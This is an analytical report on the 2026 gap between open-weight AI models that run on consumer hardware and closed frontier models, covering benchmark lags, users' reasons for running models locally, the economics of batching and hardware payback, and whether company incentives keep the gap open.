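Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August 2026, was closer to the frontier. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, put it only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, and by yaroslavvb's reckoning GLM-5.2 matched it 3.4 months later, in mid-June. An open-weight model that fits on a gaming card took until mid-August to come close, a little over five months after GPT-5.4's release. The true lag may be longer, because an earlier closed model may already have reached the slightly lower score of 52.

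### The newest home models on the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* covers open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. In early December 2026, Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini shared first place with 300 points, followed by Nanbeige4.3-33B with 299 and then Qwen3.8-27B.

Raschka's method gives only a minimum lag for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by 9 June, so the frontier passed 300 on or before that day. Qwen4-35B-A3B came out on 4 December, at least 178 days later. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 66 days at release, which is too low to be very informative. By 3 December, it was at least 177 days behind.

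| Model | Released | Scale | Closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | Intelligence Index, 2025 version | o3-mini | 180 days |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (hosted) | February 2026 | ECI | o3 | about 315 days |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | about 160 days or more |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Progress Index | Claude Fable 5 or earlier | at least 178 days |

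The scales differ, so the index may partly explain the February model's much longer lag. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged in April that two small models from around that time, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, matched GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That suggests a lag of six to eight months.

In early December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, the best open-weight model of any size had 337, and the best home-sized models, which run on a gaming card, had 300. The 31-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models was about the same size as the 37-point gap between the best open-weight model and the best home-sized ones.

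That gap has probably widened since August. When Qwen3.8-27B came out, the best closed model had between 323 and 337 points. The top closed score then rose by at least 31 points in under four months, while the best score among small models hardly moved. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, from November, gave Qwen3.8-27B 303 points and Nanbeige4.3-33B 306. The firm's updated estimates then lowered Nanbeige to 299. Qwen3.8-27B presumably fell by a similar amount, so Qwen4-35B-A3B's 300 would be a few points better than Qwen3.8-27B's updated score.

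The Progress Index may understate that improvement. Artificial Analysis measured 5.6% for Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test, while Unsloth lists a score of 21.2 for Qwen4-35B-A3B on the same test. The testers may have used different set-ups, but a nearly fourfold difference would be hard to explain that way.

The class of up to 40 billion parameters also excludes models that the largest consumer machines can run. A desktop with 128 GB of memory can hold a compressed model of around 120 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is about that size, beats Qwen4-35B-A3B on the Intelligence Index, so the owner of such a desktop is somewhat closer to the frontier than the owner of a gaming card.

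### What the scores leave out

A home copy may not reach these scores, and limiting its reasoning to save time may lower them more than compression does. In November's list, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-27B 303 points at its highest reasoning effort, 290 at medium, 283 at low and 262 with reasoning off. If a laptop is so slow that its owner turns reasoning off, the model scores about the same as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from April, with reasoning on (261).

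An average score also combines skills with very different lags. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 on agent tasks, against 46 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but was far behind on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. GPT-5 scored −10, Qwen3.5-27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45. This fits the evidence that small models can learn skills more easily than they can store facts. A model run at home may be less than six months behind the frontier when it mostly edits code, but may be years behind on questions about obscure subjects.

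### Longer tasks

The research organisation METR uses a more concrete measure of what an agent can do than a gap in points. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The November 2025 version of Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released that February. That is a lag of more than eight months, and Kimi K2 is far too big for consumer hardware. METR doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen4-35B-A3B.

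An indirect estimate is possible because Epoch AI noticed, when it launched the ECI, that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon:

ratio of task lengths ≈ 2^(gap in points ÷ 5)

The average gap of 7 points in October 2025 then means that closed models could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as open-weight models. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February 2026, the best closed model in Epoch AI's table was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 156.6 points. It led Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by almost 12 points, which implies that it could complete tasks about five times as long. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete a task that takes a person ten hours, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could complete one that takes about two hours.

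This conversion is rough because the relationship dates from 2025, and Epoch AI has re-estimated its scores since then. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is much smaller in the newer table. If that change is typical, each point now represents a larger difference, and the true ratio is higher than five.

### Models that nobody can buy yet

Closed laboratories finish and test a model before they sell it, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. For example, Epoch AI dates the first publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Measuring from the announcement would lengthen Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's lag from 315 days to 432, although the released version of o3 may have differed from the announced one.

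The release date is the right one to use when choosing between a local model and a subscription, since nobody can subscribe to an unreleased model. Public scores give only a minimum for the gap between home users and the most powerful systems in existence. Makers of open-weight models also hold models back for testing, but home users can't run those either.

### The same lag can mean a bigger gap

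A lag in months translates into a gap in ability only through the speed of progress:

gap in points = lag in months × points gained per month

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, speeding up around April 2024. Progress seems to have sped up again in 2026. The best score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. It has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's page on Qwen 3.5 Flash. Even if it reached 173 only in December, the rise since April would be about 1.8 points a month, assuming updates to the index haven't stretched the scale.

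If the frontier advances 1.1 points a month, a home model six months behind is 6.6 points short, and at 1.8 points a month it is 11 points short. By the conversion above, the best closed model could complete tasks 2.5 times as long as the home model could at the slower rate, and 4.6 times as long at the faster one. Even if home models always arrived exactly six months late, they would have to improve faster each year to keep the gap in ability from growing.

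### A target that stays put

Models that run at home can catch up to a given frontier model even as they fall further behind the newest ones. GPT-5 was the best publicly available model in August 2025, and small open-weight models matched its overall score by April 2026. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B came close to GPT-5.4.

Claude Fable 5, with 323 points, is a natural next target. If the consumer-hardware lag stays between 6 and 12 months, a model that fits on a gaming card should match that score by June 2027. Forecasts based on recent progress vary widely with the period used. In November's list, Qwen3.8-27B is 42 points ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released four months earlier. At that rate, the remaining 23 points would take just over two months, but at the rate since August, well over a year.

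Even a small model that equalled Fable 5's total might do so through better agent work while still knowing far fewer facts.

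## Why do people want to run agents themselves, and does it save money?

The best home models trail the frontier by months, but they have plenty of users. Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models, had 8.9 million developers a month by July 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools*. Unsloth reports more than 10 million downloads of its models a month. Neither figure shows how many people run agents at home, because Ollama also rents out models in a data centre, and a company's servers may download the same file repeatedly.

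In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that 30% of those who chose open-weight models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. But many of these developers rent open-weight models from a hosting company, so users' own accounts are more helpful than the survey for understanding why people want to run models on their own hardware.

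### Privacy and working offline

Mikael writes mostly proprietary code and doesn't trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with it. Hegghammer (2026), an academic who studies jihadist propaganda, explains in *Are local LLMs worth it?* that he wanted a safe way to process such material, so in 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090 cards. Closed services sometimes keep customers' data even when customers would rather they didn't. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

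Hegghammer now almost never uses the model on his own graphics cards. He rents larger open-weight models from TensorX, a European company that promises not to store chats, and trusts it with his taxes, emails and diary. That kind of promise is enough for many people. A local model suits people who don't want to rely on a company's word, or whose employer or ethics board won't let them.

Even when the model runs locally, an agent with web access can send private files somewhere it shouldn't. Whoever runs the model also has to secure it. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open-weight models.

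A local model also works without an internet connection. darkink (2026), in *Local AI Only?*, describes working from a coffee shop on Mondays without joining its Wi-Fi, using a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. Tunguz (2026), in *5x for Free*, quotes a participant in the online discussion mentioned earlier, who estimated that Claude Opus made work 15 times faster and a fully offline Qwen model made it 5 times faster. Tunguz says the trade is worth it for many people. These figures are one person's impression, but a fivefold speedup could be reason enough to accept a clearly weaker model.

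### Access that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Access returned at the start of July, after about 20 days.

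No one can switch off a downloaded model this way. It will also behave the same next month, whereas a company can replace or retire a hosted model. But a home user can't download anything as good as Fable 5, so a local model is a fallback during such an outage rather than a replacement. Anthropic's other models also stayed available throughout. An open-weight model that many companies host gives some of the same protection, since customers can switch hosts.

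Open weights also give users some protection from price rises. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Mikael thinks companies are selling commercial tokens at a loss and expects the price to "blow up in everyone's faces". Customers of a closed model would then have to pay more or switch models, whereas users of an open-weight model could keep it and move to any host that charges less. People who run the model at home don't pay the token price at all.

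### Changing the model

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit and modify open models among the reasons for their growing use. Jha, for example, deleted experts from a Qwen model to see what each one does, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Most of the compression research described earlier also needed access to the weights.

Home users can retrain models too, within limits. A common method called LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Since December 2026, Unsloth's software has been able to do this directly on a compressed file the user has already downloaded, according to Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026). Mozilla's report also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The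 broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

### Independence for countries and institutions

Governments have similar worries. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads. Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. India subsidises more than 38,000 graphics processors for its developers, at about 65 rupees an hour.

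The wish for independence is a stronger reason to use open weights than to run models on a home computer. A hospital or ministry that wants independence can run a much larger model on its own servers, or rent one from a domestic company. But it would then depend on the companies that develop open-weight models, which are often Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

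### From a release to a working agent

A new model usually appears first on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. The files are in a format meant for researchers and data centres. If the model has a new kind of layer, someone has to add code to the inference engine to compute it. Someone else converts the weights to llama.cpp's GGUF format and compresses them to several sizes. The user then needs a program that downloads a file of the right size and gives the harness an address to send its requests to. Ollama does this with a single typed command, and LM Studio does it through a graphical interface.

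People can now try a new model within days of its release. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on Friday 4 December 2026, and Unsloth offered compressed versions the same day. By Monday evening, Mikael had tried the model on a work task and published the result. Unsloth also has a command that connects Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses to a local model. A "lean" option starts Claude Code with only four tools, which should reduce the long first wait that nasutton measured on a laptop.

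The chain began as one person's experiment. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Gerganov first described llama.cpp in March 2023 as a way to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, and wrote "This was hacked in an evening". The chain is still fragile, and three years later Gerganov warned that different parties develop the components between the user's request and the model's answer, so the result is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". Willison reposted this to explain why it is hard to find local models that work well with coding agents. A poor answer may come from a faulty conversion or a bug in the engine, but the user will usually blame the model.

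### Who pays for the tools?

Nearly all of this software is free to use, and companies pay for much of the work. Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Ollama has raised $88 million from investors and had 14 employees in July. It earns money by running models that are too big for someone's laptop in its own cloud and charging for the processor time, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. Unsloth also has investors, and the venture firm Lightspeed lists it among its companies in *Unsloth*.

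Ollama therefore earns more when users need more than their own machines can run. Other companies profit from local use. Hegghammer points out that Apple, Nvidia and AMD market hardware to people "pursuing the dream of the local model". Microsoft optimises Qwen3.8-27B for Nvidia cards and connects it to GitHub Copilot. If one of these companies lost interest, others could probably maintain the tools, because the code of llama.cpp is public and its licence lets anyone continue developing it.

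The models themselves are harder to replace. In Tunguz's count, two of Alibaba's Qwen models made up 53% of all mentions of models for local coding. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) surveyed 59 American and Chinese models. All 17 Chinese models had open weights, while 64% of the 42 American ones were closed. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, existing files would still work and volunteers could still compress and adapt them, but they could not easily train a successor. By the formula given earlier, training Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one RTX 5090 more than 500 years.

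### One reading of the weights, many users

Lower cost is the most common reason for choosing open-weight models, but the most common difficulty with them is high infrastructure or computing costs, which 27% of developers named in Mozilla's survey. Whether running a model at home saves money depends largely on batching (processing many requests together), which data centres can do but a single user mostly can't.

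To generate the next token for a group of users, a chip reads the weights once and then each user's own KV cache:

time per step = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Each step produces one token for every user. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s. Suppose it costs its owner $3 an hour and runs the 29 GB, 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, and that each user's agent has a history of 16,384 tokens, which takes up 1.07 GB.

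| Users | Time per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 ms | 111 | 111 | $7.51 |
| 8 | 11.3 ms | 89 | 711 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 18.9 ms | 53 | 1,689 | $0.49 |

With 32 users, each gets about half the speed a single user would, but a token costs only a fifteenth as much. The single-user figures in the first row apply to home use unless several agents are working at once.

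Batching more users together stops helping once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Each token takes 54 billion operations, and the H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one token's arithmetic takes 0.027 ms. Reading the weights takes 8.7 ms, enough time to compute about 320 tokens. For short chats, which have little cache to read, hosts can therefore keep gaining from batching up to about 320 users.

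Agents are harder to batch because each user needs a separate cache. Reading one agent's 1.07 GB cache takes 0.32 ms, about twelve times as long as the arithmetic for the token. The caches of 320 such agents would need 344 GB, so a chip runs out of memory long before it reaches its arithmetic limit. Hosts can make room for more caches by spreading one copy of the weights over several chips.

Batching saves electricity too. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports 1.6 watt-hours per query for closed models in the cloud and 5.9 to 10.3 for models on a Mac Studio. The cloud figure is an estimate from the literature, and the Mac ran different, very large models, so the exact ratio means little. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of batching on the Mac, which serves one request at a time at full power.

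Competition passes some of these savings on to customers. Anyone may host an open-weight model, so Gundlach and colleagues expect hosts to charge little more than the processors cost them. Nagle and Yue, researchers quoted by MIT Sloan, compare the result to a commodity market. But prices still vary widely. OpenRouter lists 23 hosts for Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, and they charge from $0.449 to $3.20 per million output tokens.

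### What a home machine's work is worth

A home machine pays for itself once its owner has avoided enough hosting fees:

payback time in days = hardware price ÷ (hosted price of a day's work − a day's electricity)

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies, but it assumes that a model writes two tokens for each one it reads, whereas agents read more than they write.

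The $3,500 Strix Halo desktop might reach 20 tokens per second running Qwen3.8-27B with a drafter, which is at most 1.73 million tokens a day. A $5,000 RTX 5090, installed in a computer the owner already has, runs the same model at 100 tokens per second and can generate at most 8.64 million tokens a day.

OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $2.08 per million output tokens, weighted by each host's traffic. At that rate, a full day's output from the desktop would cost $3.59 to rent, and a full day's output from the card would cost $17.97. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) gives a household electricity price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, the Finnish average in September 2025. Many households pay more, but at this price a day's electricity costs $0.44 for the desktop if it draws 140 watts, and $2.18 for the computer with the card if it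 draws 700.

This leaves out the input, which makes up most of an agent's bill. Consider again the task with 40 rounds that each add 1,500 tokens, and suppose that the model writes 500 of these and the other 1,000 are file contents and test results. The model writes 20,000 tokens in total. A hosted service, however, charges for the whole history in every round, which adds up to 1.21 million input tokens. Only 40,000 of them are new, and hosts give a large discount on the rest because the results are still in their cache:

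task price = new input × input price + repeated input × cache price + output × output price

On Alibaba's own service, Qwen's model costs $0.50 per million tokens for new input, $0.05 for repeated (cached) input and $3.00 for output. At those prices, the task costs 14 cents, but it would cost 67 cents without caching. At the average prices that OpenRouter's customers paid, it costs about 12 cents, two thirds of which is for input. With the lowest-priced host for this mix of tokens, it costs 2 cents.

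At home, repeated input only uses memory, so counting input makes the home machine look better. The card could finish the task in about 210 seconds and the desktop in 17 minutes, not counting time for tests and other tools. The table shows how long each machine would take to pay for itself.

| Compared with | Desktop, all day | Desktop, 2 hours a day | Card, all day | Card, 2 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
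| Output only, average price | 3 years | 37 years | 10 months | 10 years |
| Whole tasks, average price | 12 months | 12 years | 3 months | 3.4 years |
| Whole tasks, cheapest host | 8 years | 96 years | 2.3 years | 28 years |

For someone who buys a machine to save money, the right comparison is with a cheap host, and a machine used two hours a day never comes close to paying for itself against one. The cheapest host for this task also generates 104 tokens per second, slightly faster than the card in the example. That host may use a more compressed copy of the model than other hosts do, but the home user also runs a more compressed copy.

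Assuming that the card works all day is also generous, because it could finish 411 tasks in that time and few people have that many useful ones for a small model. A team is more likely to have enough work. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated that an RTX 5090 takes 8,772 days to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. Scaling that to 30 million tokens a day, which the paper considers typical of a small team, gives about 292 days. The card can serve several of the team's requests each time it reads the weights, as hardware in a data centre does.

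Owning hardware can be far cheaper than renting if there is enough work for it to do. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) ran models on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and found that the same work cost 2 to 26 times less than on a cloud service. One benchmark run cost $0.19 instead of $4.89. However, that server is not consumer hardware, and its costs are so low because it batches many requests and stays busy.

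### Prices that don't stand still

The table assumes that hosted prices stay where they are, but the price of a given level of performance has been falling several times over each year. Suppose the saving from a home machine halves every year. Added up over all future years, it comes to only 1.44 times the first year's rate:

total saving = yearly saving at the start ÷ ln 2

In that case, a machine that would take more than about 17 months to pay for itself at today's prices will never do so. This includes the card when it is used two hours a day, even compared with the average host's prices.

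Halving may be too pessimistic. Part of the fall in prices comes from better small models, which owners of home machines can also download. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell fastest for high performance, by about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest level they studied. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August. The hardware may also keep its value. An RTX 5090 bought at its launch price would have more than doubled in value by September 2026, though buyers shouldn't count on that happening again.

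### Who saves money?

People who already own a suitable computer, perhaps for games or video editing, pay only for electricity, which comes to about half a cent for the example task on either machine. The cheapest host charges four times that. Comparisons that count only electricity are therefore misleading for anyone who would have to buy a computer. The Finnish electricity price above comes from one such comparison, in which a small model that processed sensor readings on a laptop's graphics card was 134 times cheaper than the cheapest cloud model.

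A home machine also suits steady, undemanding work. Hegghammer still uses the local Qwen3.8-27B to check an archive of 3,000 notes for formatting errors and broken links. The job is easy but uses many tokens, and it doesn't matter if it takes all night. Hosts compete for this work too, and Doubleword charges half its normal output price for this model if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The discount helps with thousands of independent notes but not with an agent, which needs the answer from one round before it can start the next.

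Many reports of large savings compare a small local model with a big closed one. Mikael pays $200 a month for GitHub Copilot and estimates that using only Claude would cost $500. Hegghammer cites an average cost of $7.63 per task for Claude Fable and $0.26 for the DeepSeek model he now uses for almost everything. Anyone who can do their work with Qwen3.8-27B will save a lot by switching from the expensive model, but they can get most of that saving by renting the small model. For $200 a month, they could rent it for about 1,600 of the example tasks, or more than 50 a day.

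Buying hardware loses money when use is light, when the work often needs a stronger model, or when a person has to wait for a slow machine. Hegghammer thinks Qwen3.8-27B could do about 70% of the tasks he uses agents for, but he can't always tell in advance which ones, so he avoids it when the stakes are high and time is short. He compares local models to solar panels on private roofs, which cost more per unit of power than a large solar farm, and would rather see private, efficient data centres that everyone can afford.

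People with confidential material or no internet connection can't use a hosted model, whatever it costs. darkink calls economics "not the best argument" for local AI. Several weeks after putting $20 into an account with a company that hosts open-weight models, darkink had spent less than a dollar.

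## Do commercial incentives keep the gap open?

Volunteers can compress and adapt a model but can't afford to train its successor, so home users depend on companies that give models away. Those users might reasonably suspect that the companies could bring stronger agents to consumer hardware but earn more by not doing so.

A company could act on that incentive by keeping a strong home-sized model closed, or by putting its effort elsewhere and never making one. The releases of 2026 show almost no sign that companies withhold finished models of that size, though they do withhold larger ones. Underinvestment is harder to rule out. But much of the distance to the frontier would remain even if every company published everything it had, because the strongest models wouldn't fit on a home machine.

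### What a company gives up with its weights

By August 2026, Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year at its current rate, almost all of it added since Claude Code came out in May 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. A model that runs on the user's own computer brings in no such fees. If the weights are public, other companies can also rent the model out, and they don't have to recover the cost of developing it:

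break-even price = running cost per token + development cost ÷ tokens sold

Suppose a company spends $500 million on a model and sells 500 trillion tokens before replacing it. Development then adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. If running the model costs another $1, the developer needs $2 to break even, while a rival that downloads the weights needs only $1. One such rival, Fireworks, hosts open-weight models and was already processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface for developers at the end of March.

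Competitors can also learn more from published weights than from a hosted model. A rival with the weights can train its own model on the full probabilities for each token instead of only the text, or continue training the original.

Companies that run closed services also learn from their users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that reinforcement learning has made access to real work more valuable, because companies can improve an agent on the jobs people actually give it. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate. Much of a local agent's appeal is that its sessions stay on the user's computer, but this means the developer can't use them to improve the agent.

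The best reason to suspect commercial incentives is that a home-sized model costs so little to train. Training Qwen2.5-32B took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require about 2.5 million H100 hours at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak. At $3 an hour, that is about $7 million, or roughly one hour of Anthropic's revenue. Staff, data, failed experiments and later training for agent work would add to the cost, but Anthropic could clearly afford them. It also has some of the world's strongest models to use as teachers, yet it offers no Claude model for download at any size.

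### How much would size explain by itself?

Hardware limits could explain the gap even if no company were reluctant to release its best models. Models become more capable as their size and the computation used on them increase, and a 32 GB card can hold only about 50 billion parameters at 4 to 5 bits each. Better training methods don't remove this disadvantage, because a method that improves a model with 30 billion parameters can usually improve one with 3 trillion too.

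Comparing a large and a small model that the same company has released is one way to separate the two explanations, because withholding can't explain the difference between them.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Test | Scores | Larger model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) | Qwen3.8-27B | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | 58 and 52 | open |
| Inkling 2 Small (594 billion) | Inkling 2 Mini (26 billion) | DeepSWE | 67.3 and 48.2 | open |
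| Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion) | Qwen4-35B-A3B | DeepSWE 1.1 | 75.7 and 61.8 | closed |

The first pair of scores comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The score for Inkling 2 Small comes from tests by Amazon (2026) and the score for its smaller sibling from Thinking Machines, so their set-ups may differ. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports Alibaba's own measurement of Qwen4-Max's score. On the coding test, the small model trails the large one by 14 points where the company kept the large one closed and by 19 where it released both, so size seems to matter in the same way whether or not the company releases the larger model.

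The Progress Index allows a rough estimate of how much withheld weights contribute to the gap. In early December, the best home-sized models were 68 points behind the best closed model and 37 behind the best open-weight one. Withheld weights can't explain those 37 points, because the open-weight model is already public. Suppose Anthropic released the weights of the closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and other companies used it to improve their small models until these were again 37 points behind the best open-weight model. Home models would gain 31 points, a large improvement, but more than half of the 68-point gap would remain.

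Memory limits can't explain why the largest open-weight models trail closed ones, however. Amazon compared several of them on public tests and on private tasks drawn from its own businesses, from retail to chip design:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (private) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
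| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats all three closed models on the public test, but it trails each of them by at least 20 points on the private software tasks and by even more on the longest tasks. Amazon chose these tasks, and its own model, Ergo, leads the open-weight models on them, which is some reason to doubt the ranking of Ergo against Kimi. Amazon also has an interest in the closed models, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells the Claude models to its cloud customers. But FrontierSWE v2, a public coding test whose leaderboard Amazon doesn't run, shows a similar gap. The three closed models scored between 62.3 and 69.9, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 30.2.

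Moonshot and Amazon released these models without having to fit them into a home computer, so the closed companies' advantage must come from something other than that limit, such as more computing power, better training data or, as Lambert argues, experience of real work. Closed models may also be larger, but their companies don't publish parameter counts. Revenue from hosted use pays for computing power, and the use itself provides experience of real work. Commercial success can therefore keep closed models ahead even when their rivals release everything.

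### What companies released and what they kept

In the second half of 2026, companies held back their large models more often than their small ones, either selling them as a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights or never publishing them. If companies were trying to avoid losing hosted sales to home use, they would hold back the small models.

| Model | Parameters | On sale | Weights public |
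|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | early August | 12 August, reduced version |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | not yet on 17 August | 14 August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 23 October | 4 November |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 5 November | planned for the following week |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 16 November | not released |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1 December | 1 December |

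Alibaba changed course twice on whether to release its largest models. It had kept these "Max" models closed since starting the line in January 2025, while Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, took turns leading the open-weight models. In August it released Qwen3.8-Max, though the public version lacks the paid version's ability to read images and handle a million tokens of text. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed but promised smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came 18 days later. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local use.

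Home users lost little directly when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, because the model would need 1.2 TB of memory at 4 bits. Alibaba also did not use its control over the model to raise the price. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost at launch. Alibaba faces competition from other models even when no one else can host its own.

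The small Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest counterexample to the suspicion that commercial incentives keep the gap open. Van Weelie (2026) found in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* that three days after the weights came out, Alibaba still had no hosted version for sale, while another provider was already selling access to the model. Alibaba gave up the chance to be the only seller, even briefly, of the strongest model that could run on home hardware at the time.

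*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot opened paid access to the model on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, only Moonshot could sell the model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a faster version at twice the price. If Moonshot replaces it as quickly as the previous Kimi, after about three months, this head start will cover perhaps an eighth of its time as the company's best model. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot probably would not have promised the weights of such a strong model so soon if it were determined to protect hosted sales.

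Meta's releases fit the suspicion better. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which it made by distilling its larger Muse Spark to 30 billion parameters and compressing the result to fit in 24 GB of memory (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, but by then it had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Outsiders can't easily check such explanations, since a company that withholds its best model for safety also keeps the income from it.

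According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company first sold the model with closed weights so that outside testers could look for dangers before the public release. Two weeks after that announcement, it released Inkling 2 Mini, the home-sized model, with open weights from the start.

Microsoft earns a great deal from hosted AI, but its Foundry Local engine lets people run models on their own hardware instead. The company can afford to offer this partly because local models still work inside products it sells, such as Windows and GitHub Copilot.

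None of these examples shows how hard the companies tried. A company could release every small model it makes and still devote a very small share of its computing power to them. In mid-2026, Interconnects described local agents as a large and "mostly ignored" market, which suggests that companies were neglecting it more than suppressing it. Since then, Alibaba, Meta and Thinking Machines have all released models meant for local agents, so companies appear to be neglecting the market less.

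Better evidence would come from the small, cheap models that closed companies sell. If OpenAI hosted a model that would fit on a gaming card and was much better than anything people can download, that would be a clear case of withholding. Qwen3.8-27B scored about the same on the Intelligence Index as GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, so Luna, at least, was not far ahead. But OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, and the model may be too big for a home machine.

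### Why give a model away?

A company that sells one of two things people use together gains when the other becomes cheaper. Language models need chips, data centres and computers, so companies that sell these have a reason to give models away or promote free ones.

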